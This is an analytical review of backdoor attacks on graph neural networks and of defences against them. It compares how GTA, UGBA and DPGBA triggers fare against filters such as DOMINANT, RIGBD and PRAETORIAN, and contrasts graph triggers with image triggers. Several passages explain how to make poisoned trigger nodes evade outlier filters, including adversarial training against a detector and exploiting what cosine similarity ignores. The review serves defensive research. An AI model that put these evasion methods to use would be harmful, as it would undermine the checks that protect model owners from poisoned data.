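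A high ASR after training-time filtering is therefore weak evidence that the filter missed the triggers. The 98.49% for GTA on Cora could mean that DOMINANT missed all 30 trigger nodes, or that it removed them and the test triggers worked anyway. Screening the test nodes would have shown which of these happened, because a trigger node with extreme features should be just as easy to spot at test time.

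This still doesn't explain the difference between small and large graphs, because the test triggers also stayed in place on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where the ASR fell to almost nothing.

### Does the number of victims matter?

Pan and colleagues used more victims than the others on the small graphs (40 on Cora and 160 on PubMed) and the same numbers on the large ones. The figures for Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv match those in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024), an earlier defence paper. Pan and colleagues write that the filter cuts the links of the nodes it flags, but they don't give its cut-off or say whether they applied it to test nodes.

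If the cut-off was again 3%, it was very tight on the small graphs, Cora and PubMed. Forty victims on Cora have 120 trigger nodes, which brings the training graph to about 2,286 nodes. A 3% cut removes about 69 of these, so at least 51 trigger nodes must remain. On PubMed, there are 480 trigger nodes and the cut removes about 488 nodes, so the filter can catch every trigger node only if it removes no more than about eight clean ones. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the cut is several thousand nodes or close to it, easily enough to include every trigger node. This fits GTA's results well, since GTA survived only on Cora and PubMed.

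But this explanation doesn't fit UGBA, which fell to 0% on Cora with the same 40 victims and 120 trigger nodes. The filter may not need to remove a whole trigger. If only one of the three trigger nodes has a link to the victim, removing that node cuts off the other two. A filter on Cora would then need to find only 40 nodes, and 69 removals could be enough. This may have happened with UGBA, but the same reasoning could apply to GTA, so the filter's capacity can't be the only cause. Pan and colleagues may also have used a larger cut than 3%.

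The other two experiments also count against capacity as the main explanation. In Yang and colleagues' test, PubMed had only 120 trigger nodes, so a 3% cut was large enough to remove them all, yet GTA was unaffected. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of victims on Flickr from 40 to 200, and with the filter, the ASR of the older attacks stayed near zero throughout. The trigger nodes' share of the graph doesn't seem to matter either. In Yang and colleagues' test, they were 0.8% of the nodes on PubMed, where the filter failed, and 1.2% on OGB-arxiv, where it worked.

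### Same names, different attacks and filters

GTA and DOMINANT are general designs whose settings can differ a great deal between experiments. The version of GTA that Yang and colleagues tuned for strength lowered clean accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 75.9% with just ten victims, a loss an owner might well notice. In the original experiment, GTA left clean accuracy on Cora at 83.6%, only 0.3 percentage points below a network trained on the clean graph. The two generators must have produced quite different triggers, so there is no reason to expect the same filter to find both equally well.

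The filters may have differed just as much. *GAD-NR* (2023), which uses DOMINANT for comparison, describes an encoder and a feature decoder with two graph-convolution layers each. The documentation for *DOMINANT* in PyGOD, a software library, gives defaults of four layers in total, equal weight for features and links, and a cut that flags 10% of the nodes. On PubMed, that cut would remove about 1,589 nodes instead of 477. Yang and colleagues tuned their baseline defences on validation data without information about the triggers, which probably favours clean accuracy and could lead to a filter that removes too few nodes to catch an attack.

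The evidence is strongest for UGBA on OGB-arxiv. In all three experiments, filtering reduced its ASR from about 98% or more to below 2%. In Yang and colleagues' test, the triggers were still attached to the test nodes, and clean accuracy fell only from 66.0% to 64.6%. The matching result for GTA is less convincing. Although ASR fell to zero, clean accuracy fell from 62.7% to 38.9%, so the filter may have damaged the classifier along with the backdoor. Pan and colleagues saw no such damage on the same graph, where clean accuracy was 66.9% after filtering.

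On Cora and PubMed, DOMINANT is less reliable than the original zeros suggest. It can find all the triggers of GTA and UGBA when the defender also screens test nodes and the settings suit the attack, but a defender who only cleans the training graph can't rely on it. The three experiments report the ASR after filtering but not the share of trigger nodes that DOMINANT flagged, so they don't directly show whether the triggers on the small graphs were hard to detect or still worked after being detected.

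## Why an added node is easier to separate than a changed image

On PubMed, the trigger nodes of GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean nodes, whereas the distance filter that Chen and colleagues tried on face pictures removed no poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues explain such differences by how attackers make the triggers. They write that a trigger should be indistinguishable from clean inputs, which attackers on images commonly achieve by restricting it to a small patch or to changes too faint to see. Attackers on graphs instead create new samples. Unless the attack is designed to keep these within the normal range, the generator may produce outliers, because a network memorises them easily. A simple outlier detector can then remove them.

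The claim covers only attacks that don't try to make their triggers look ordinary, and Zhang and colleagues ran their filter on graphs but not on images. "Indistinguishable" is also too strong for images, since the frequency detector of Zeng and colleagues found nearly all the stamped and blended triggers in their main tests. The argument can still explain why a blended picture so easily passes a filter that measures distance from ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues leave out most of the argument's steps, but these can be derived from the formulas for blending and graph convolution.

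### An image trigger starts from a real picture

Blending a trigger image k into a photograph x at blend ratio α changes the photograph by a distance of exactly α‖k − x‖. At α = 0.02, the ratio used for the faintest cartoon trigger, no colour value can change by more than 5.1 grey levels.

The blending formula also limits how unusual the result can be. If m is the mean picture, then

‖x′ − m‖ ≤ (1 − α)‖x − m‖ + α‖k − m‖

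The right-hand side is a weighted average of two distances, so it can't exceed the larger of them. A blended picture is therefore no farther from the mean than the photograph or the trigger image, whichever is farther.

Suppose every pixel value is 120 in the mean image and 180 in the photograph, and the trigger image is pure white, with every value at 255. Blending in the trigger at a ratio of 0.02 raises the photograph's values to 181.5, so they are 61.5 above the mean instead of 60. No other trigger image could move this photograph farther from the mean at that ratio, and a 2.5% increase is hard to detect among the ordinary differences between photographs.

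A stamped patch replaces pixels completely, so its protection from detection comes from its small size rather than a low blend ratio. A 3-by-3-pixel patch on a 32-by-32-pixel photograph leaves 99% of the photograph unchanged.

A new node has no original to stay close to. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) sets formal limits for both altering existing nodes and adding new ones. It studies attacks at test time, without a backdoor, but the limits apply equally well here. An attacker who alters existing nodes may change each feature by at most a small amount ε, while an attacker who adds nodes only has to keep each feature between the smallest and largest values in the dataset. On Cora, where each node is a paper and each feature is 1 if a given word appears in it and 0 if not, this would allow an added paper to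 contain all 1,433 words in the dictionary.

Backdoor generators can be even less constrained. GTA's successors compute trigger features as X = W_f · h, which has no upper or lower limit, although the data format may impose one. If a feature can only be 0 or 1, the owner can reject a node with a value of 7 without training an autoencoder.

Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that this freedom helps both the attacker and the defender, at least in a simplified graph network without nonlinear steps. Against an undefended network, an attacker who adds nodes can do at least as much damage as one who changes existing nodes and links, on an equal or smaller budget. The proof replaces each false link between two nodes with a new node joined to both. The attacker gives the new node features that have the same effect as the false link, then adjusts them to do more damage.

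But each adjustment either makes the new node less similar to the victim or leaves their similarity unchanged. A defender can then cut every link whose two nodes are less similar than any linked pair in the clean graph, which can reduce the damage below what the false links would have caused. This second result assumes that all nodes of a class have identical features, which is not true of any real graph. It still describes the mechanism well, because the attacker strengthens the attack by making the new node less like ordinary data.

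### Mixed into the item or added beside it

The two kinds of trigger also differ in what a filter scores, and this may matter more than the size of the change. A filter gives a poisoned image one score for the trigger and the genuine content together, but it scores a trigger node separately.

In the earlier example, the trigger image was 150 units from the mean, but blending it into a photograph gave a picture only 91 units from the mean. If the attacker could add the trigger image to the dataset as a separate item, the filter would measure the full 150 units.

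A defender can inspect a trigger node by itself because a graph network mixes the node's features with the victim's only when it classifies the victim. With a blended image, the attacker has already mixed the trigger into the photograph before the defender sees it. The mixing itself is similar in both cases. In the earlier convolution example, the trigger node's features entered the victim's sum with a weight of 0.25, much as a trigger image enters a photograph at the blend ratio.

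Some filters don't fully separate an added node from its neighbors. DOMINANT's encoder uses graph convolutions, so a trigger node's code also contains information from the victim and from other trigger nodes. A filter that uses only raw features avoids this mixing, but it can't detect when a node doesn't fit its surroundings.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, draw the same contrast between injected nodes and triggers that blend with pixels, and point out a practical advantage. Once defenders have found the trigger nodes, they can delete them and recover the victim as it was. Deletion doesn't correct a false label in the training data, but the victim's own features were never changed. To recover a blended photograph, the defender would have to compute

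x = (x′ − αk)/(1 − α)

and would need to know both the trigger image and the blend ratio. In practice the defender throws the whole picture away. That costs little in a training set, but a service that has to classify the picture can't do it.

Separate trigger nodes are also easy to compare with one another. Liu and colleagues found that on Cora, almost all of the GTA trigger nodes that link directly to victims had the same features. UGBA's varied more, but were still much more alike than clean nodes are. On PubMed, every such node had exactly one link in both attacks. Blended images also share a pattern, but in each image it is combined with a different photograph.

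Repetition can also hide a trigger from an autoencoder. Liu and colleagues warn that if many trigger nodes are identical, the autoencoder may learn to rebuild them with little error. This could help explain why outlier filtering stopped UGBA but not GTA, whose triggers are nearly identical, when Pan and colleagues tested both on Cora. Trigger nodes made up about 5% of the training graph in those tests. This explanation is only a guess, because the two groups may have trained GTA differently.

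### Why the generator prefers large features

The generator is trained only to make the attack succeed, and outliers help it do that. It therefore learns to produce them, a shortcut that Zhang and colleagues describe, even though no one intended it to.

A small calculation shows how the reward works. Suppose a surrogate model adds up evidence for the target label and converts the total s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The victim's own features contribute −1, and the trigger contributes 0.5 for each unit of its size. The generator tries to minimise −log p:

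| Size of trigger features | Total evidence s | Probability of target label | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

The loss keeps falling as the features grow. The gains get smaller, but nothing in the formula ever makes a larger feature worse.

Graph networks are vulnerable to an added node because of how they combine neighbours' values. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, point out that a single outlier can move a sum or a mean as far as an attacker likes. For example, the mean of five neighbours with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 is 10, and changing the 40 to 400 raises it to 82.

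Geisler and colleagues propose a smooth version of the medoid, which is the item with the smallest total distance to all the others. In this example the medoid is 3 in both cases. The method limits the damage as long as the attacker controls less than half of the total weight in the victim's sum. On a version of Cora, it made networks about three times as robust to false links overall, and about eight times as robust for nodes with few links. They didn't test backdoors. Their method would remove much of the benefit an attacker gets from extreme features, but a network could still learn to recognise a trigger whose features are of ordinary size.

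Zhang and colleagues have some direct evidence for the shortcut. When they forced their generator to produce ordinary-looking features without compensating for it, the attack was less successful than GTA and UGBA. In a test on Flickr without any defence, the ASR also fell as they gave this requirement more weight. These tests don't show whether the attack became less successful because of how the network learns or because a weaker signal reaches the victim.

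Image attackers have the same incentive, since a stronger blend at test time raises the ASR. But pixel values cannot exceed 255, and in BadNets and blending a person chooses the pattern and its strength by hand. In GTA and UGBA an optimiser chooses the features, and nothing keeps them to an ordinary size.

### What cosine similarity misses

To defeat pruning, Dai and colleagues gave UGBA's generator a rule that constrains only the cosine similarity between linked nodes, not the magnitude of their features.

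The loophole follows from the definition. Multiplying a vector a by a positive number c multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by c:

cos(ca, b) = (ca · b)/(‖ca‖ ‖b‖) = cos(a, b)

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so (0.9, 0.1) and (9, 1) have the same cosine similarity with every other vector. For both, it is 0.994 with (1, 0) and 0.781 with (1, 1). But in a graph convolution, (9, 1) adds ten times as much to the victim node's sum.

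Measurements by Pan and colleagues show how well UGBA satisfies its own rule. They computed feature homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, using cosine similarity. The table gives averages:

| Dataset | Clean nodes | GTA trigger nodes | UGBA trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.177 | −0.117 | 0.158 |
| PubMed | 0.265 | −0.046 | 0.202 |
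| Flickr | 0.320 | −0.106 | 0.277 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.835 | −0.101 | 0.800 |

The feature vectors of GTA's trigger nodes point slightly away from those of their neighbours on average, which is rare enough in a citation network to look suspicious. UGBA's trigger nodes are only a little less aligned with their neighbours than clean nodes are. A defender who measured direction alone would therefore find UGBA much harder to detect than GTA, but in the original experiment DOMINANT, whose reconstruction error also depends on the size of the vectors, stopped both.

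The defender can close this loophole with little extra computation by also measuring the length of each feature vector. This would catch a node whose vector has length 9 among nodes whose vectors have length 1, but not a trigger node whose vector has a normal length.

### How large does a trigger node have to be?

A calculation with a single graph convolution suggests that trigger nodes don't have to be extreme to work, so an attacker may be able to avoid the problem.

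Suppose a victim has four neighbours, each with four links in total. The victim and its neighbours all have features of size 1 that point in the same direction, towards the correct class. Before the attack, each of these five nodes has a weight of 1/sqrt(5 × 5), or 0.2, in the victim's sum, so their combined signal is 1.

The attacker now links one trigger node to the victim, and the trigger node has no other links. Counting each node as its own neighbour, the victim has d = 6, its old neighbours still have d = 5, and the trigger node has d = 2. The original signal becomes

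1/6 + 4/sqrt(6 × 5) ≈ 0.897

and the trigger node's weight is 1/sqrt(6 × 2), or 0.289. To cancel the original signal, its features must point the opposite way and have a size of 0.897/0.289, or about 3.1.

With three trigger nodes, each linked only to the victim, the victim has d = 8. The original signal is then

1/8 + 4/sqrt(8 × 5) ≈ 0.757

Each trigger node has a weight of 1/sqrt(8 × 2), or 0.25, so the three together have a weight of 0.75. A size of about 1.0 is now enough, the same as for an ordinary node.

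Part of the effect comes from the new links alone. Attaching three nodes lowers the original signal from 1 to 0.757 even if their features are all zero. Pan and colleagues give a general formula for the change in a victim's representation, with one term for the changed weights and another for the changed features.

The required size depends heavily on the victim and on how the attacker arranges the links:

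| Victim's original neighbours | One trigger node | Three trigger nodes, each linked to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 4.3 |

If the attacker links the three trigger nodes to one another but only one of them to the victim, that node needs a size of 4.4 for the victim with four neighbours. This is more than a lone trigger node needs, because the extra links lower the node's weight and a single convolution doesn't carry the other two nodes' features to the victim. Yang and colleagues show that attacks differ in how many links they make to the victim. One attack with three trigger nodes learned to use one link on Cora and three on OGB-arxiv.

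An attacker can therefore gain influence by using large features or more trigger nodes. Yang and colleagues prove a more general version of this trade-off. Each extra node adds a risk of detection, but no node has to look extreme on its own.

The calculation also keeps the network's weights fixed, which makes the attacker's task harder than it really is. Training on poisoned data can teach the network to react to weaker signals. Suppose the trigger uses a feature that is zero in all the clean nodes. Training can then give that feature four times the weight of the others without affecting any clean prediction. A single trigger node of size 1 now contributes 4 × 0.289, or 1.15, which outweighs the original signal of 0.897. (A feature that no clean node has would itself be suspicious, but the same can happen with a rare combination of common features.)

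An attacker who blends a trigger faintly has to rely on the network learning it from poisoned images. In a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, a trigger blended in at 0.02 needs a score 49 times as large as the photograph's to cancel it, because the photograph keeps 0.98 of its weight. There is no reason to expect a Hello Kitty cartoon to score that highly before that training. The attacker also can't make the cartoon's pixel values 49 times larger, because they must stay between 0 and 255. An attacker on a graph can compensate for a weak association by using larger feature values, but the outlier filter detects those.

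### The case that graphs are harder to defend

Yang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue, with good reason, that graphs are harder to defend than images.

People can often see that a picture has the wrong label, but they can't check a node's label this way. The model receives a PubMed paper as 500 word weights and a set of citations, and nobody can tell from these whether the label is right. An expert could read the paper itself, but a bank checking the label on a payment account may have no equivalent source.

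Yang and colleagues also argue that a graph trigger can have any shape and number of nodes, can be densely or sparsely linked, and can sit anywhere in the graph. A defender who searches for dense groups of nodes will therefore miss sparse triggers. The researchers add that methods borrowed from images often work badly on graphs, because links and message passing change how both attacks and defences behave.

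*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) studies models that generate new graphs. It calls image triggers, such as a pair of glasses or a stop sign, noticeable and says that statistical analysis of image features can filter them out. It describes its own trigger, a small subgraph, as stealthy.

Both sides choose examples that favor their own conclusions. Zhang and colleagues compare image triggers that attackers keep small or faint with graph triggers that have no size limit. The diffusion paper compares conspicuous image triggers with a graph trigger that its designers consider stealthy. We can't learn much about images and graphs in general from either comparison.

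Yang and colleagues have a stronger case, but much of it concerns other detectors. Checking labels can help a person find poisoned images, although the 115 in the face-recognition experiment were hidden among about 600,000 pictures, and some attackers use only correctly labelled pictures. A graph's owner doesn't have even this limited advantage. Varying the trigger's shape hinders a defender who searches for one particular shape. But a filter that scores each node's features works the same way whether three trigger nodes form a triangle or a chain, so the variation gives a node with extreme features little protection.

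Zhang and colleagues' argument applies to attackers who haven't prepared for an outlier filter, while Yang and colleagues consider attackers who use the freedom of graphs to hide. A generator that can make a feature ten times too large can also give it an ordinary value, and an attacker who knows which measure the defender uses can choose values that pass it, as UGBA's designers did for pruning.

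## Trigger nodes made to resemble clean nodes, and detection by influence

Zhang and colleagues, who showed that an outlier filter removes the triggers of GTA and UGBA, present an attack in the same paper that gets past the filter, the distribution-preserving graph backdoor attack (DPGBA). Like the older attacks, it attaches three new nodes to each victim, but the attacker trains the generator to give these nodes ordinary features so that they aren't outliers.

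### Training the generator against a detector

DPGBA's generator has the same design as UGBA's. The attacker trains it together with a detector, a network that takes in a node and returns the probability d that the node belongs to the original graph. Both networks train on the same quantity:

L_D = Σ log d(clean node) + Σ log(1 − d(trigger node))

Training adjusts the detector to raise L_D and the generator to lower it, as in a generative adversarial network, a design better known for producing realistic pictures. A trigger node that the detector recognises, with d = 0.1, adds log 0.9, or −0.11, to L_D. If the generator improves until d is 0.9, the node adds log 0.1, or −2.30.

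The attacker has to exclude the real graph's outliers from the detector's clean examples, because if the detector learned to accept them, the generator could succeed by imitating them. Zhang and colleagues do this by running DOMINANT, the filter from their earlier test, on the clean graph and using only nodes whose reconstruction error is within a limit. The limit is one standard deviation above the mean error on Cora and 0.01 standard deviations above it on the three larger graphs.

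### Making ordinary triggers work

Ordinary features alone made the attack less successful than GTA and UGBA. Zhang and colleagues compensated by adding to the generator's training objective.

One addition rewards triggers that give different victims similar representations inside the surrogate model. If victims with quite different features have nearly the same representation, most of that representation must come from the trigger. A network trained on such victims is likely to associate the trigger with the target label.

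Another addition rewards triggers that make a victim's representation resemble those of clean nodes in the target class. For one victim and one target-class node, the penalty is

−log(S_t / (S_t + S_o))

where S_t is the cosine similarity between the two representations and S_o is the sum of the victim's similarities with nodes of other classes. If S_t is 0.8 and S_o is 0.4, the penalty is 0.41. If S_t is 0.2 and S_o is 1.0, it is 1.79.

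The attacker also gives more weight to difficult victims. A node's weight in the main objective is e^(−p), where p is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the target label when the node's trigger is attached. A node with p = 0.1 has a weight of 0.90 and one with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.41, so training concentrates on victims for which the trigger doesn't yet work.

The generator minimises

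L = L_T + αL_D + βL_E

L_T is the weighted loss for failing to produce the target label, and L_E combines the two terms about representations. α sets the weight on keeping features ordinary, and β sets the weight on making them effective. Based on tests on Flickr, Zhang and colleagues recommend an α of at least 1 when the defender uses an outlier filter, with β close to α.

### DPGBA against the outlier filter

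In the original experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same 3% filter against DPGBA as against the older attacks. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* and the PRAETORIAN paper by Yang and colleagues later ran this kind of filter against DPGBA too. The table shows the ASR.

| Dataset | Original, no filter | Original, filter | *Robustness Inspired*, filter | Yang and colleagues, filter |
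|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.7% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| PubMed | 92.6% | 91.8% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| Flickr | 96.4% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| OGB-arxiv | 95.1% | 92.4% | 93.3% | 94.0% |

These experiments gave different results for how well the filter stops GTA and UGBA on small graphs, but in all of them it hardly affected DPGBA. A stricter cutoff probably wouldn't help much, because the trigger nodes' reconstruction errors on Flickr and OGB-arxiv were close to the mean error of clean nodes. A defender would have to delete a large part of the graph to remove them.

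The attacker prepared for this filter by using DOMINANT to choose the detector's clean examples. Zhang and colleagues report that the triggers also got past several more advanced outlier detectors, so the attack isn't tailored only to DOMINANT.

They then removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed, using PubMed and OGB-arxiv. Without L_D, the attack worked about as well as before on an undefended network, but the filter removed almost all the triggers. Without L_E, the ASR was lower both with and without the filter. So the detector makes the triggers hard to find, and the terms about representations recover the attack success lost by hiding them.

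### Triggers taken from the graph itself

Attackers can also make a trigger look ordinary by starting from real data. EUMC, a 2024 attack, takes its triggers from the attacked graph. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, Liu and Li (2025) present CP-GBA, which also starts with pieces of the graph.

In CP-GBA, the attacker picks nodes from the target class and copies each one with enough nearby nodes to make a trigger. A graph network turns these pieces into representations, and k-means clustering uses them to select a small set of typical pieces. For each victim, the attacker attaches the trigger whose nodes have representations most similar to the victim's. CP-GBA also trains the copied pieces to make the attack stronger, which can also move them away from the real data they came from. SBA-Samp copies features from clean nodes too, but it chooses those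 nodes at random and leaves the features unchanged.

Liu and Li mainly wanted to make triggers work on networks trained in different ways. On PubMed, they report an ASR of 92.6% for DPGBA against a network trained on labelled nodes, but only 19.6% against GraphPrompt, which adapts a pre-trained network to a new task with few labels. The GraphPrompt network was a poor classifier even on clean data, with an accuracy of 43.3% across three classes. Still, a trigger that escapes the filter can fail because the owner trains the network in a way the attacker didn't expect.

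### Dropping links and watching the prediction

Even a trigger with ordinary features has to change the victim's classification. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* presents a defence, RIGBD, that relies on this. All four designers of DPGBA worked on RIGBD.

Detection by influence involves training a network on the poisoned graph, removing links and checking which predictions change. Removing the link to a trigger should change the victim's prediction sharply, while a clean node seldom depends so much on one neighbour. Removing one link at a time, the first approach tried for RIGBD, worked when a trigger had a single link to the victim. When it had two, the trigger still reached the victim through the other link. This approach also took 42.56 seconds on OGB-arxiv, compared with 0.09 seconds for the method RIGBD now uses.

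RIGBD instead drops each link in the graph with a probability of one half, classifies the nodes again, and repeats this 20 times. On average, a trigger is cut off from its victim in 10 of the 20 rounds if one link connects them, 5 if two do, and 2.5 if three do.

Each node's score is the sum over all rounds of

KL(p, p_k)

where p is the list of class probabilities with all links in place, p_k is the list in round k, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. If dropping a link changes a victim's probabilities from 95% target label and 5% true label to 10% and 90%, that round adds about 2.0 to its score. If a clean node's probabilities change from 90% and 10% to 85% and 15%, the round adds about 0.01.

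For this test, the network leaves out each node's own features and uses only its neighbours'. If a node were instead averaged with four neighbours, its own features would make up a fifth of the result. Removing two links would raise that share to a third, which could change the prediction even if no neighbour were malicious. Without the node's own features, the average of the remaining neighbours stays the same in expectation. The RIGBD paper proves this under simplifying assumptions, including that a node's features depend on its class and have limited size. It also proves that large chance deviations become less likely as more neighbours remain.

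Clean nodes with few links could therefore cause false alarms, but on most graphs they scored far lower than victims. On Cora, clean nodes with one to three links had average scores of 0.51 to 0.66, while UGBA's victims averaged 12.70. The gap was narrowest on small graphs where linked nodes often belong to different classes. On one of these, a network of university web pages called Texas, the averages were 0.65 to 1.48 for clean nodes and 4.10 for victims.

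RIGBD then ranks the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target label. It goes down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treats the nodes above that point as victims. The final training keeps these nodes and their triggers in the graph, and lowers the probability that the network gives to the target label for them.

Deletion alone is a weak defence. In one test on OGB-arxiv, with far fewer rounds and a lower drop rate, RIGBD found only 17.4% of DPGBA's victims. Removing those victims and training normally left an ASR of around 80%, but training against the target label reduced it to 1.86%. Even after RIGBD's designers removed every DPGBA trigger from the training graph of Cora, triggers at test time still had an ASR of 34.72%, more than twice the 14.29% expected by chance. The designers suggest that the triggers imitate the usual neighbours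 of nodes in the target class.

### Conflicting results for RIGBD

RIGBD's designers report an almost complete success against DPGBA, with an ASR of at most 0.33% on six graphs and little or no loss of clean accuracy. Pan and colleagues also found that RIGBD worked, with an ASR below 15% for all the node-injection attacks they tested, DPGBA included. But Yang and colleagues found that most DPGBA triggers still worked. The table shows the ASR of DPGBA after RIGBD:

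| Dataset | Victims, *Robustness Inspired* | ASR, *Robustness Inspired* | Victims, Yang and colleagues | ASR, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 | 0.01% | 10 | 75.48% |
| PubMed | 160 | 0.03% | 40 | 95.88% |
| Flickr | 160 | 0.00% | 160 | 85.66% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 0.00% | 565 | 61.48% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that RIGBD is sensitive to attack strength. When they reduced UGBA's victims from 40 to 10 and lowered a similarity threshold, the ASR after RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44%. But they changed both settings at once, so the number of victims may not be the cause. RIGBD's designers tested DPGBA with only 10 victims on Cora and still got an ASR of 0.05%. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, the two groups used the same number of victims and got opposite results.

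Yang and colleagues also argue that a densely linked trigger can keep its influence when it loses some of its links. This is plausible for OGB-arxiv, where their version of DPGBA made three links to each victim, but it doesn't explain the result on Cora, where that version made only one.

RIGBD's ranking rule may have contributed. If a clean node has the highest score and the next two nodes are victims, RIGBD takes the clean node's label as the target label and stops before selecting any victims. A small change in the ranking could therefore make a nearly perfect defence fail completely. This is only a guess, but it fits Yang and colleagues' results for UGBA, where RIGBD reduced the ASR to zero on two graphs and had almost no effect on the other two.

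Pan and colleagues' result carries some weight because they were promoting a competing defence and so had no reason to favour RIGBD. But Yang and colleagues tuned their attacks for strength before testing any defence, and their version of DPGBA may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. RIGBD can clearly stop some versions of DPGBA, but a defender can't assume it will stop a version with different settings.

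### Well-predicted nodes and influential nodes

PRAETORIAN gives each node two scores. For the internal score, the defender trains an autoencoder that rebuilds a node's features from its surroundings while the features themselves are hidden. The error for one node is

error = (1 − cos(x, x′))³

where x holds the real features and x′ the rebuilt ones. The score is 1/error. If the cosine similarity is 0.5, the error is 0.125 and the score is 8. If it is 0.99, the error is 0.000001 and the score is a million.

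DOMINANT flags nodes that it reconstructs badly, while PRAETORIAN flags nodes that it reconstructs unusually well. Both can be signs of a trigger. An extreme node is hard to reconstruct, but the nodes of one trigger often follow a pattern that the attacker repeats at every victim, so an autoencoder given two of them can predict the third. Pan and colleagues found that DPGBA's nodes aren't very similar to their neighbours, but a node can be predictable from neighbours that it doesn't resemble.

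To compute the external score, the defender trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, hides one node's features at a time, and measures how much the class probabilities of that node's direct neighbours change. RIGBD is based on a similar idea, but it tests the effect of losing links instead of the influence of a node.

PRAETORIAN then combines the scores, giving more weight to the one that finds more suspects, and passes each node's score along its links so that a suspicious trigger raises the score of its victim. It ranks the labelled nodes, finds the largest gap in scores within the top 10%, and continues only if at least five nodes above the gap share a label. It then uses these victims to find the trigger nodes around them. The defender deletes the victims and triggers from the training graph, but still uses them in the final training as examples that shouldn't receive the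 target label.

### Why an effective trigger must leave a trace

Yang and colleagues justify the two scores with a theorem. Let Δ(T) be the change that a trigger T causes in the victim's class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. They divide this change into two parts:

Δ(T) = EI + IC

The external influence (EI) is the sum of the changes that each trigger component causes on its own. The internal correlation (IC) is the change that the components cause only in combination. Suppose each of three trigger nodes raises the target label's score by 0.5 on its own, and all three together raise it by 4. Then EI is 1.5 and IC is 2.5.

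The theorem assumes that an effective trigger changes the class scores by at least some detectable amount Θ, so that ‖Δ(T)‖ ≥ Θ. It then follows that

‖EI‖ ≥ Θ/2 or ‖IC‖ ≥ Θ/2

The proof is that if both parts were smaller than Θ/2, their sum would be smaller than Θ, which contradicts the assumption. An attacker can shift influence between individual nodes and their combination, much as in the earlier one-layer example, but can't make both small while keeping the trigger strong.

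The assumption holds less well for some attacks, because a victim that is already close to the target class needs only a small change to be misclassified. The theorem also doesn't cover clean nodes. In a citation graph, a paper with a single citation may depend heavily on that one neighbour, and the same inequality would apply. Only experiments can show whether triggers have more influence than clean nodes.

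PRAETORIAN doesn't compute EI and IC either, because the defender would already have to know the victim and the trigger, so it uses two scores in their place. Yang and colleagues compared these scores with the exact values of EI and IC for 1,000 triggers and a set of clean groups of the same size on Cora and PubMed, using the known positions of the triggers. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, was 0.66 for the external score and 0.61 for the internal score. The scores correlate with EI and IC, but too loosely for the theorem to guarantee detection.

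### What PRAETORIAN found

Yang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN against SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. It reduced the average attack success rate from 85.01% to 0.55%, and average clean accuracy was only 0.62 percentage points below that of a network trained on the clean graph. PRAETORIAN found 91.20% of all trigger nodes, and 98.64% of the nodes it flagged were trigger nodes.

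PRAETORIAN raised very few false alarms on graphs without an attack. In five runs on each graph, it flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr, an average of 2.2 out of 19,717 on PubMed, and an average of 3.2 out of 169,343 on OGB-arxiv. A filter that always removes 3% would delete more than 470 clean nodes from the training part of PubMed. PRAETORIAN avoids this because it doesn't have to remove any nodes.

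The two scores find different attacks. The table shows the ASR on OGB-arxiv when the defender uses one score or both:

| Attack | Internal score only | External score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 0.03% | 48.64% | 0.03% |
| GTA | 95.99% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| UGBA | 0.16% | 99.06% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA | 0.02% | 92.65% | 0.00% |

The external score found none of DPGBA's trigger nodes on this graph. Yang and colleagues explain that the nodes of a DPGBA trigger all link to one another, so when one is hidden, the others still produce its effect. The internal score, which doesn't need a classifier trained on the poisoned labels, found 86.55% of DPGBA's trigger nodes. Even these nodes therefore cause a detectable difference in the graph's features and links, which DOMINANT doesn't measure. The internal score also found most of SBA's trigger nodes, which likewise pass an outlier filter.

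The average ASR of 0.55% reflects both detection and the final training. Deletion and normal retraining alone left an average ASR of 66.07%. The final training can also make up for missed nodes. PRAETORIAN found only 75.55% of GTA's trigger nodes on PubMed, but the ASR still fell to 0.27%. Precision and recall are therefore better evidence than ASR of how detectable the triggers are.

### Attacks designed to evade PRAETORIAN

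Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about their defence, PRAETORIAN. One attacker had a full copy of it and searched for triggers that would survive it. PRAETORIAN found 86% of that attacker's trigger nodes and reduced the ASR to zero. The attack also lowered clean accuracy on Cora to 71.56%, so an owner might have noticed it without a defence.

Another attacker used weak triggers in training and full-strength ones at test time, following Chen and colleagues' method for images. The training triggers had fewer nodes and smaller features. PRAETORIAN found 89% of their nodes on average, and the ASR fell to zero in all five settings. Weakening the training trigger therefore protected this attack much less than it protected the blended glasses, although PRAETORIAN is also far more elaborate than the distance filter that missed the glasses.

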